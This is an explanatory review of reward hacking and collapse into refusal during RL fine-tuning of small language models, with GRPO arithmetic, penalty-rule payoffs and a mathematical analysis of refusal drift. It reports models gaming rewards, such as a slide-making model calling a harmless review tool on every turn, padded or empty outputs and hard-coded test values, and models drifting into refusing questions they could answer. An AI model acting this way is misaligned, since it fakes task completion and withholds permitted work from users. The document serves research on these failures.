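# Reward hacking and low-effort policies in the reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of small language models

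## Reward hacking, small models and low-effort policies

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning adjusts an existing language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Small models sometimes learn to do almost nothing during this training. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model being trained to build slide presentations ended up calling a harmless "review" tool on all 35 of its turns. It made no slides and still received a total reward of 0.35.

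Behaviour like this has several possible causes. The model may have too little capacity for the task, or it may succeed too rarely at the start for training to reinforce success. The reward may favour the wrong behaviour, or training may be unstable. These causes need different remedies. For example, using a larger model does not fix a reward that favours empty work. The small models discussed here have roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a researcher can fine-tune many of them on a single graphics processor.

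### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models: the policy is the model itself, the situation is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy therefore assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. A refusal is one possible response, so training can make it more likely and real attempts less likely.

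An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with a reference answer, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 or 0. A format reward depends only on the form of the output, such as whether the answer sits between the right tags. A model can therefore score much higher on format than on correctness. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), an answer-only model followed the required format 100% of the time, but its answers exactly matched the reference only 24 to 37% of the time, depending on the dataset.

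A penalty rule gives +1 for a correct answer, subtracts λ for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Developers use it to reduce hallucination because a plain right-or-wrong score rewards confident guessing, as *Abstention as an Action* explains (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds the break-even accuracy, λ/(1+λ). A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers.

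Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea using a proxy reward, which is used in training, and a true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders.

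Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two. Cleaning only the attic therefore gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0), although the owner values it less (1 against 2). An incomplete proxy does not always reverse the owner's preferences. If it also gave 1 for the bedroom and left out only the kitchen, it would never rank two choices of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

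Automatic checkers are proxies too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that grades only the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the result has to be. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a proxy reward earns less true reward than a base policy. That threshold works poorly for small models because many of them could hardly do the task to begin with. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), researchers trained a policy against a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scores reasoning steps. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3 to 4%. Accuracy had almost no room to fall, yet the policy was clearly being rewarded for something other than correct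 answers.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs and a scorer gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the output's advantage:

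advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four outputs is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their population standard deviation is 0.433. The correct output therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong output has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct output more likely and those of the wrong outputs less likely, with a stronger effect when the advantage is further from zero. A clipping rule discourages large updates.

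If all four outputs are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The starting success rate is therefore very important. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no correct output. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will be all correct or all wrong.

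Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If a group contains four wrong answers and two of them earn 0.1 for having the right tags, the rewards 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 produce advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, exactly as 1, 1, 0 and 0 would. So when nothing else in the group differs, as is the case for a model that never solves the problem, a tenth of a point for tags can push the policy as hard as a full point for correctness. Some researchers leave the division out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that questions with only a few correct answers among many wrong ones then count for less, and that these may be the most useful questions to learn from.

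The same arithmetic helps explain why a low-effort policy can persist once it has taken over. If every sample is the same refusal, every sample gets the same score, so the reward doesn't change the policy. Collapse is this concentration of the policy on one behaviour, which leaves its samples too similar for it to learn anything else.

Many versions of GRPO include a KL anchor, a term in the training objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. The term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model, taken over outputs from the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and a coefficient, β, sets its weight against the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes periodically replacing the starting model with the latest policy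 as the reference for this comparison. The slide-making run dropped the term by setting β to zero. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* and found that their models did consistently better without it.

### What low effort looks like

A low-effort policy earns reward, or avoids losing it, by refusing, answering minimally or taking a harmless action instead of attempting the task. Refusal is the natural form under a rule that penalizes errors by λ and does not penalize refusals.

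When the reward gives separate points for format, the easiest way to score may be to output the correct pair of tags with little or nothing between them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that collected format points while failing the problems. It attributes this to a reward that added format points to correctness points instead of counting format only when the answer was right.

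Minimal answers also appear without any format reward. Liu and colleagues at Meta rewarded models for matching the correct label on content that might break the company's rules. Over training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became meaningless text followed by a bare "True" or "False". The measured rate of factual errors also fell, largely because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that could be wrong. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the developer needs the explanations, which the reward did not score.

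For a model that uses software tools, low effort can mean repeating a harmless action until the episode ends. In the slide-making run, the review tool always reported success, even on an empty deck, and each success earned a reward of 0.01. A call to make a slide, however, could fail and lose points. In programming tasks, the equivalent is a program that hard-codes the values the tests expect instead of computing them.

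Low-effort output can be long. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length. Its average response grew from 107 to 193 words, while the share of responses that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

Low-effort reward hacking is older than language models. A 2013 program played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that raised its measures of progress. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely. During development, it had sometimes settled on pressing no buttons, because internal counters in the games kept rising while it waited and its objectives counted that as progress.

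### Capacity and success rate

Capacity is how much a model can represent. Researchers approximate it by the number of parameters, or by the number that training changes, which can be far smaller. The slide-making run, for example, changed about 40 million of 7.6 billion parameters. The success rate, p, is the share of a model's attempts at a task that are correct. It depends on the task and on earlier training as well as on capacity.

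A small model can therefore have a high success rate on easy tasks. Adding two short numbers or naming the capital of a large country takes few steps and appears often in training text, so extra parameters help little. A large model can also fail at a task that looks modest. At step 200, long before its final state, the slide-making model completed 95.8% of its assignments. An open model with 120 billion parameters completed 31.2% of the same assignments, mainly because it kept failing to write its tool calls in the required form. The smaller model had enough capacity to make slides, whatever caused its 35 empty reviews.

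Larger models are often more successful. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* found that untrained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters almost never produced its complex output templates correctly, while 3-billion-parameter models averaged between 6% and 50%, depending on the template. After GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter models followed the structured templates at least 98.5% of the time, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model still scored 0% on one of them. The smaller model may have been unable to represent that template, or it may never have produced it during sampling, so that no group contained a success to reinforce.

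One way to tell these explanations apart is a warm start, meaning supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning. It can raise the success rate without adding parameters, so if the model then learns the task, capacity was not the obstacle.

### Three cases that look alike

A model that has stopped attempting questions may be responding correctly to its reward. Under a penalty rule, abstaining is the best available policy on any question where the model's success rate is below break-even accuracy. In an example from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model at first answered one hard problem every time and was wrong in 48.4% of attempts. Training with a penalty cut wrong answers to 7.8% and raised abstention to 70.3%, and at λ = 5 the model abstained on every attempt. Break-even accuracy at that penalty is 83%, and the model's original success rate was about 52%, so abstaining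 earned more reward than answering. A developer who wants the model to answer has to change the penalty or raise the success rate.

Training can also fail to find the policy that earns the most reward. Che and colleagues used a penalty rule to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model soon refused nearly all of them, including a set of easy questions that it got right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. That accuracy is above the rule's break-even point, so the model would have scored higher by answering. More capacity to recall facts would not have helped, since the model could already answer these questions. Skalse and colleagues similarly observe that some famous examples of reward hacking do not maximise even the proxy reward.

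In the remaining case, the scorer rewards work that the model has not done. Sahoo and Shenk used a reward that did not depend on whether a response answered the question. During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 while accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, and a KL anchor with β = 0.02 did not prevent this. The reason accuracy fell is uncertain. The reward kept rising with length beyond the 256-token output limit, so the answer line at the end may have been cut off, or the model may have learned to avoid committing itself to an answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same divergence with an error-prone checker. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the pattern held in all five repetitions.

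Only this last case is reward hacking in the strict sense. A refusal under a penalty rule earns the zero that the rule assigns to refusals, so it isn't being mis-scored as an answer. Che and colleagues call research on the over-optimization of proxy rewards "orthogonal" to their own because their training score is also the goal in deployment. The formal definition from Skalse and colleagues is broader. If a developer sets λ higher than the actual harm of an error, the proxy may rank refusals above attempts that the developer would have preferred, which makes the pair of proxy and true reward hackable. It is still useful to call this a badly set reward, since the developer can fix it by changing λ and doesn't need a better scorer.

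Average reward rises both when a scorer rewards empty work and when a model stops answering questions it used to get wrong, because each refusal replaces a penalty with a zero. The training curve therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. More informative checks are to force the model to answer, to compare the reward an attempt would receive with the reward for refusing, and to read the outputs that scored well.

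A single run can combine two of the cases. The slide-making model was rewarded for reviewing an empty deck, which is reward hacking. It also missed a policy with a higher reward. The environment rewarded each gain in quality, so a deck matching the model's average quality at step 200 would have received at least 0.72, about twice the reward from the 35 reviews.

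## Payoff calculations: when a safe answer beats an attempt

The calculations below show when a model earns more reward on average by declining a task than by attempting it. They take the model's success rate, p, as given.

### Break-even accuracy

Under the penalty rule, an attempt earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is therefore

p − λ(1 − p)

while abstaining always earns 0. Answering is better only if p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, which means that p must exceed λ/(1 + λ). Solving for the penalty instead gives λ < p/(1 − p), so the penalty has to be smaller than the odds of a correct answer.

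Take two models that face the same question with λ = 1. A model with p = 0.7 expects 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 from answering, and a model with p = 0.3 expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The stronger model should always answer and the weaker one should always refuse, although the developer gave them the same reward. Other penalties make the two models agree:

| Penalty λ | Break-even accuracy | Reward for answering at p = 0.7 | Reward for answering at p = 0.3 |
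|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 | −6.0 |

Low ability therefore leads to refusal only when the penalty is high enough. The best policy also changes abruptly at break-even. With λ = 1, a model that is right 51% of the time should always answer and one that is right 49% of the time never should, though answering changes the expected reward by only 0.02 per question in either case.

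The rule comes from pattern recognition, where *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that the system should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. The penalty rule has the same structure. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ, so scaling the error loss to 1 gives c = 1/(1 + λ).

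*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 4 and a threshold of 80%. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the classifier's chance of being right falls, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

A developer can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving partial credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty of λ for an error is equivalent to giving 0 for an error and λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining. At λ = 3 the credit is 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores under the penalty rule. GRPO's normalization removes this shift and rescaling, so both versions produce the same advantages. Replacing the penalty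 with the equivalent credit therefore won't make a model trained with GRPO more willing to answer.

### Knowing which questions to answer

Training sets usually mix questions a model can answer with questions it can't. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and λ = 4.5, which puts break-even accuracy at 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. A model that answers only the easy questions averages 0.225 over the whole set, while one that answers everything averages about −1.48. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, refusing everything is its best policy, even though it could answer half the questions with 90% accuracy.

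Che and colleagues calculated the best policy for this mixture when the model has an imperfect internal signal of which questions it knows. The best policy answers 46.9% of the questions with a strong signal, 25.9% with a medium one, and 3.5% with a weak one. The share of questions worth answering therefore depends on how well the model can tell which ones it knows, as well as on its accuracy.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence. The argument rests on this example rather than on a measurement.

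Large models can also score higher by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic 4,326 short factual questions and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. A model that could pick out the questions it knew and answer only those would have scored above zero.

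### Length penalties

A length penalty creates a similar choice between reasoning and answering at once. Suppose, for example, that a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and 500 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.1. If the reasoning raises the model's success rate by 0.3, it increases the expected reward by 0.2. If it raises the success rate by only 0.04, it lowers the expected reward by 0.06, so the model does better to answer at once.

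The deciding factor is the lift, which is how much reasoning raises the success rate. Reasoning may give no lift to a strong model that already knows the answer or to a weak model that fails either way. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that a question's difficulty, measured by the model's accuracy on it, poorly predicted where changing the length of reasoning would improve accuracy.

The form of the length penalty also matters. In a formula that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length, where γ is a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Whether reasoning raises the expected reward therefore depends on the proportional gain in accuracy. Suppose the penalty for reasoning is still 0.1 and an immediate answer has none. A model whose accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.54 with reasoning then expects 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.486, less than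 the 0.50 it gets by answering at once. A model whose accuracy rises from 0.05 to 0.09 expects 0.081 instead of 0.05. If the penalty applied to every output, reasoning would lower both models' expected reward by 0.06. Penalizing only correct answers therefore gives a weak model less reason to skip reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much length penalties harm accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding one to a correctness reward often lowers performance. However, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, shortened reasoning with a small penalty per token and preserved accuracy. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) penalized a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 0.5 for length on a task with two possible answers, and its accuracy improved. This can happen partly because extra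 tokens do not always help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaked at an intermediate length, so a penalty that trims output beyond the peak need not reduce the number of correct answers.

NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy under length penalties to poor optimization, including biased advantage estimates and a loss of variety in the model's outputs. After correcting these problems, its researchers cut output length by more than 70% and still exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods. A fall in accuracy after a developer adds a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that short, wrong answers earned the highest reward.

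Training can even move a model away from the behaviour its reward favours. In *To Think or Not to Think*, a 4-billion-parameter model received more reward for shorter outputs, whether right or wrong. Its reasoning first became shorter with no loss of correctness, then grew longer again, mainly in wrong answers, although shorter outputs still earned more reward.

Small penalties and bonuses matter most when the options otherwise earn the same reward. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action. Xu applies this to correct answers, where a slight length penalty makes the shortest one best. By the same reasoning, if a model never solves a problem, a slight length penalty makes the shortest output best, and a slight bonus for tags favours an empty pair of tags. A model that solves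 the problem 30% of the time would lose 0.3 in expected reward by not trying, so a penalty of 0.01 does not change its best policy.

### What a weak model gets to learn from

If each output is independently correct with probability p, the chance that a group of n outputs contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of eight, this is about 8% at p = 0.01 and 94% at p = 0.3.

Outputs in the same group differ much more often in other ways. If the weaker model uses the right tags half of the time, more than 99% of its groups contain outputs both with and without them. If 5% of its attempts use a shortcut that fools the scorer, the shortcut appears in about 34% of groups, over four times as many as contain a correct answer. Most updates then reinforce the tags or the shortcut.

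Rare successes get a stronger push when they occur, but this makes up for only a little of their rarity. A single correct output in a group of eight has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, if the others all score 0. Averaged over all groups, the advantages of correct outputs sum to about 0.2 per group at p = 0.01 and 3.3 at p = 0.3, a sixteenfold difference. A model with p = 0.01 would need about 280 samples per prompt to have the same 94% chance of seeing a success that a model with p = 0.3 has with eight. This arithmetic doesn't depend on model size, so a large model faces the same difficulty on any task that it solves 1% of the time.

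### How starting probabilities change the result

The research group Geodesic explored a related effect with a toy model posted on the forum LessWrong. The policy can fail and earn nothing, make an honest attempt, or use a hack that collects the reward without doing the task. Honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, so they earn 0.8 on average, and the hack always earns 1. The policy stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. Each update changes an action's score in proportion to the product of the action's current probability and the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward.

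An action that is common at the start can therefore grow faster than a rare one that has a higher reward. Suppose the policy starts with a 90% chance of failing and a 5% chance of each of the other actions. The average reward is 0.09, so the honest attempt gets a push of 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.036 and the hack gets 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.046, which means the hack grows faster. If the honest attempt instead starts at 9% and the hack at 1%, the pushes are 0.065 and 0.009, and the policy learns honest attempts first.

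This head start is temporary. Once honest attempts dominate, the average reward approaches 0.8, so training barely reinforces them further, while the hack still earns 0.2 more than the average. With enough training, the policy converges on the hack. Honest attempts also get a smaller head start in a less able model. If they succeed only 30% of the time, the same starting probabilities of 9% and 1% give them a push about 2.5 times as strong as the hack's, compared with 7 times before.

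Those pushes are averages over everything the policy might do. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples, runs from the same starting point ended in different places, depending on which actions the policy sampled in the first few steps. Some starting points that led to honest attempts in the averaged calculation led to the hack in some sampled runs. The group stresses that its toy model does not prove that language models behave this way. The toy model has three actions and one task, and the success rate of honest attempts never improves with training.

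### Changing success rates and intended refusals

These calculations hold p fixed, but training is supposed to raise it. A model with p = 0.3 loses an average of 0.4 per attempt at λ = 1, so refusing is its best policy for now. If practice raised p steadily to 0.7, the later gains would have cancelled the early losses by that point, and each further attempt would earn an average of 0.4. GRPO does not account for that future gain, and a model that has stopped answering gets no more practice. Che and colleagues prove that training can also suppress answers that would earn more reward on average than refusing.

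The designer may also want the model to refuse below break-even. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends penalizing errors to remove the incentive to guess. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks it examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

Results that OpenAI published for two of its models show that the scoring rule can determine which model ranks higher. On a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. With a penalty of λ = 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini's average score is −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is −0.04. Any penalty above about 0.04 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

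Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold, t, and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and 90% means a penalty of 9. They want the threshold in the prompt because the harm of an error varies with the question, the application and the user. Their proposal concerns tests, but the same rule can also serve as a training reward. With λ = 9 in training, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, so most small models will have to abstain on most hard questions.

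## Mathematical analysis of how training drifts into refusing everything

Training can lead a model to answer no questions even when the penalty rule gives the highest reward for answering many. Che and colleagues derive how this happens when training changes the model gradually, in whatever direction currently raises its reward. In their analysis, the effect of the reward and the KL anchor's pull towards the starting model both weaken as answers become rare, so almost nothing moves the model back once it has stopped answering.

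### The shared vanishing factor

The analysis separates the decision to answer from the content of the answer. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function:

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

At v = 0 the model answers half the time, and at large negative values it almost never answers. The slope of the answer probability σ(v) is σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which measures how much the probability changes when v changes slightly. The slope is 0.25 at an answer rate of 50%, about 0.01 at 1%, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%.

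If an answer earns m on average and a refusal earns 0, the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Its gradient, the rate at which it changes with v, is

reward gradient = σ′(v) × m

The gradient has the correct sign, since it favours answering whenever the model's success rate is above break-even accuracy, but it is too small when the model rarely answers. Only attempted answers can show whether answering earns more reward than refusing, and a model that answers one time in 10,000 produces very few of them.

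For a choice between answering and refusing, the divergence that the KL anchor penalizes is

KL = σ(v) log[σ(v)/σ(v₀)] + (1 − σ(v)) log[(1 − σ(v))/(1 − σ(v₀))]

where v₀ is the starting model's value of v. Differentiating with respect to the answer probability gives the difference between the current and starting log-odds, which is v − v₀. Multiplying by the slope σ′(v) then gives the derivative with respect to v:

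dKL/dv = σ′(v) × (v − v₀)

The term v − v₀ pulls the model back harder the further it moves from its starting point, but it is multiplied by σ′(v), which shrinks much faster than the distance grows as the answer rate nears zero. If a model initially answers 88% of questions, v₀ is about 2. When its answer rate has fallen to 50%, the product is about 0.5 in size. At 0.1%, the distance has grown from 2 to 8.9, but the product is only 0.009.

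With the anchor's coefficient β included, the full gradient is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Suppose that an answer to a hard question loses 3.4 points on average. When the model answers 0.1% of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.001, the reward pushes the model towards refusal about 380 times as hard as the penalty pulls it back. At β = 0.05, the reward still pushes nearly eight times as hard.

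*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that the expected reward gradient for an input is close to zero when the rewards of the model's outputs barely vary. Che and colleagues add that the anchor also fails in this case. It averages over outputs from the current policy, so an answer that the policy has stopped producing hardly affects it.

The divergence penalty for refusing everything is also finite. If a model initially answers 88% of questions, its divergence when it refuses all of them is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which subtracts only 0.021 from the objective at β = 0.01. In a calculation calibrated to public benchmark results, refusing everything beat that starting policy for any β below 0.116. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

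If the KL penalty were averaged over the starting model's outputs instead, it would keep pulling the policy toward answering, because the starting model still answers. This reversed KL penalty grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero, so it holds the rate above a floor proportional to β. For the hard question above, the floor at β = 0.01 is about 0.26%. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varied outputs, lacks this advantage because its gradient also contains σ′(v).

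### Three conditions for collapse

Vanishing gradients do not cause collapse by themselves. Consider a policy with one free parameter per question, so that each v can move independently. Setting the full gradient to zero gives the point where each question settles:

v = v₀ + m/β

With β = 0.001, a question that earns 0.45 per answer settles 450 above its starting value, and one that loses 3.4 settles 3,400 below it. The model learns to answer the easy question and refuse the hard one, as the reward was designed to make it do. Only for questions very close to break-even can it learn the wrong choice. The gradient on the hard question still vanishes, but this is harmless because refusing is correct there.

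In the policies that Che and colleagues analyse, total collapse occurs only when three conditions hold together: answering every question loses score on average, the questions share a bounded readout, and abstaining is a discrete action.

Whether answering every question loses points depends on the penalty λ as well as the model's ability. In the earlier mixture of equal numbers of easy and hard questions, answering everything loses about 1.48 points on average at λ = 4.5. At λ = 1 it gains 0.1 points, and neither the theory nor the simulations produce a collapse.

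Strong models can also meet this condition if the questions are hard enough. When the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at λ = 1. Che and colleagues calculate that training the others on such questions would initially push them towards refusal, assuming they refuse whenever their confidence falls below a sharp threshold.

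A readout is the part of the model that turns an internal signal of confidence, s, into the decision to answer. The analysed version has the form

v = c × φ(s) + b

where φ squeezes the signal into the range from 0 to 1, c sets how strongly confidence affects the decision, and b is a bias common to every question. If hard questions lose more than easy ones gain, training lowers b, and this makes the model less willing to answer both. The model can protect the easy questions only by using c to separate them from the hard ones. Since φ stays between 0 and 1, the values of v for two questions can never differ by more than the size of c.

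That separation develops slowly because c grows only logarithmically with training time. In a simulation with an unbounded readout, the policy recovered and reached the highest possible score by about idealized training time t = 10,000. With a bounded readout and a weak confidence signal, the policy still answered nothing at t = 10 million.

The drift also requires that abstaining be an action the model samples during training, since otherwise the probability of answering cannot fall to zero. A model that always answers and reports its confidence separately cannot drift this way, and Che and colleagues base their proposed fix on this.

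The shared readout is the clearest theoretical link between collapse and limited capacity. Limited capacity here means that the answer-or-abstain decision has too few independent parameters to treat easy and hard questions separately. The condition does not depend on the model's total number of parameters, so a model with billions of them could still make this decision through one shared bias.

Measurements on a real model suggest that different classes of problems can share a bias. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one class of problems moved the model's verdicts on the other class about as much as on its own, "as if it shifted one bias shared by both classes". The model was choosing between two verdicts, so the measurement does not directly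 establish a shared bias toward refusing.

### Why average reward rises during collapse

A simplified version of the calculation, in which only the shared bias b changes, explains the shape of the reward curve. When answers are rare, σ(v) and σ′(v) are both close to eᵛ. Let D be the average loss from answering, with the fixed part of v folded into it. The mean reward is then about −D × eᵇ, and training changes the bias at the rate

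db/dt = −D × eᵇ

It follows that e⁻ᵇ grows at the constant rate D, so after a long time e⁻ᵇ is about D × t. Substituting this into the mean reward gives

mean reward ≈ −1/t

The loss D cancels out because a larger penalty for each wrong answer also makes the model stop giving wrong answers sooner. The anchor's coefficient does not appear either, because the anchor is too weak to affect the result.

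In the full theorem, the confidence weight c can also change. The size of the average loss then lies between multiples of 1/(t log² t) and 1/t, provided that the anchor stays weak and several other quantities stay within stated bounds. In simulation, the mean reward was about −0.007 at t = 100 and −0.0005 at t = 1,000, and the curve was nearly the same for β from 0.0001 to 0.01.

A developer watching this reward would see it rise steadily as the model drifted into refusing everything, even when answering only the easy questions would earn more. If the reward rises from below zero and levels off near zero, which is the reward for refusing, the developer has reason to check what share of questions the model still answers.

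Che and colleagues compared the trained policies with the best possible ones, using λ = 4.5 and confidence signals of three strengths. At t = 10,000, none of the trained policies answered any questions when each took its more likely action. With the strongest signal, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of questions. Replacing the KL anchor with a penalty on parameter changes raised the share answered to 46.8% with the strong signal but left it at zero with the weak signal.

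The collapsed state is a long plateau but need not be permanent. While the answer rate is tiny, c continues to grow and shifts the few remaining answers towards questions that the model is likely to get right. In one simulation, the average reward became positive at about t = 11,500, but refusing remained more likely than answering for every question until some time between t = 30,000 and t = 50,000.

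Collapse into refusal also slows the learning that could have prevented it. In another simulation, the model's accuracy could improve during training. Its average accuracy had to rise by 27 percentage points for answering everything to break even, but it had risen by only half a point by the time average reward returned to zero.

### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

The −1/t law applies to training that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO does divide by it, which changes the speed of the collapse and, when answers are rare, the effective penalty.

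Consider a group of four outputs in which three are refusals and one is an answer:

| The single answer | Its reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.433 | −1.73 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −1.125 | 1.949 | −1.73 |

The larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's increase exactly. When one output in a group of G is an answer and the rest are refusals, the answer's advantage is always √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

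If such an answer is correct with probability q, its average advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1). This is positive whenever q is above 1/2, so the effective penalty is 1, whatever λ the developer chose. At λ = 4.5, break-even accuracy is 82%, but these groups reinforce answers to any question the model gets right more than half the time.

On a question with a 70% success rate and λ = 4.5, each answer loses 0.65 on average, and groups with many answers push the model towards refusal. The push reverses once answers become so rare that most groups contain at most one. A policy with a separate parameter for this question would settle at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, where G is the group size, even though never answering would give a higher expected reward under the penalty rule.

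This distortion can work against complete collapse. If the model is equally unlikely to answer every question, single-answer groups push it slightly towards answering on average in the half-easy, half-hard mixture, where the average success rate is 55%. If the average success rate is below 50%, they still push it towards refusal on average.

Normalization speeds up the collapse into refusal while answers are still common enough for several to appear in each group. The standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as answers become rarer, so dividing by it amplifies the updates toward refusal. As a result, the mean reward rises like −1/t² instead of −1/t until the answer rate falls to about 1/G.

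Che and colleagues tested these predictions by training a four-parameter decision head on a fixed signal from a language model, with rewards from answers they had already graded. The push scaled as the answer rate to the power 0.507 with normalization (predicted 0.5) and 0.951 without it (predicted 1). When answers were rare, the size of the penalty made no detectable difference.

Discarding groups in which every output has the same reward does not stop the drift towards refusal. Those groups contribute no reward gradient, so replacing them with new samples makes each update larger but requires sampling more outputs. The expected movement towards refusal per sampled output is the same.

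*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss of information for any group with exactly two reward values. If a fraction ρ of the outputs has the higher reward, the two advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which depend on ρ but not on the reward values. Only a group that contains a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal can preserve the relative size of the penalty, and few groups in training contained all three.

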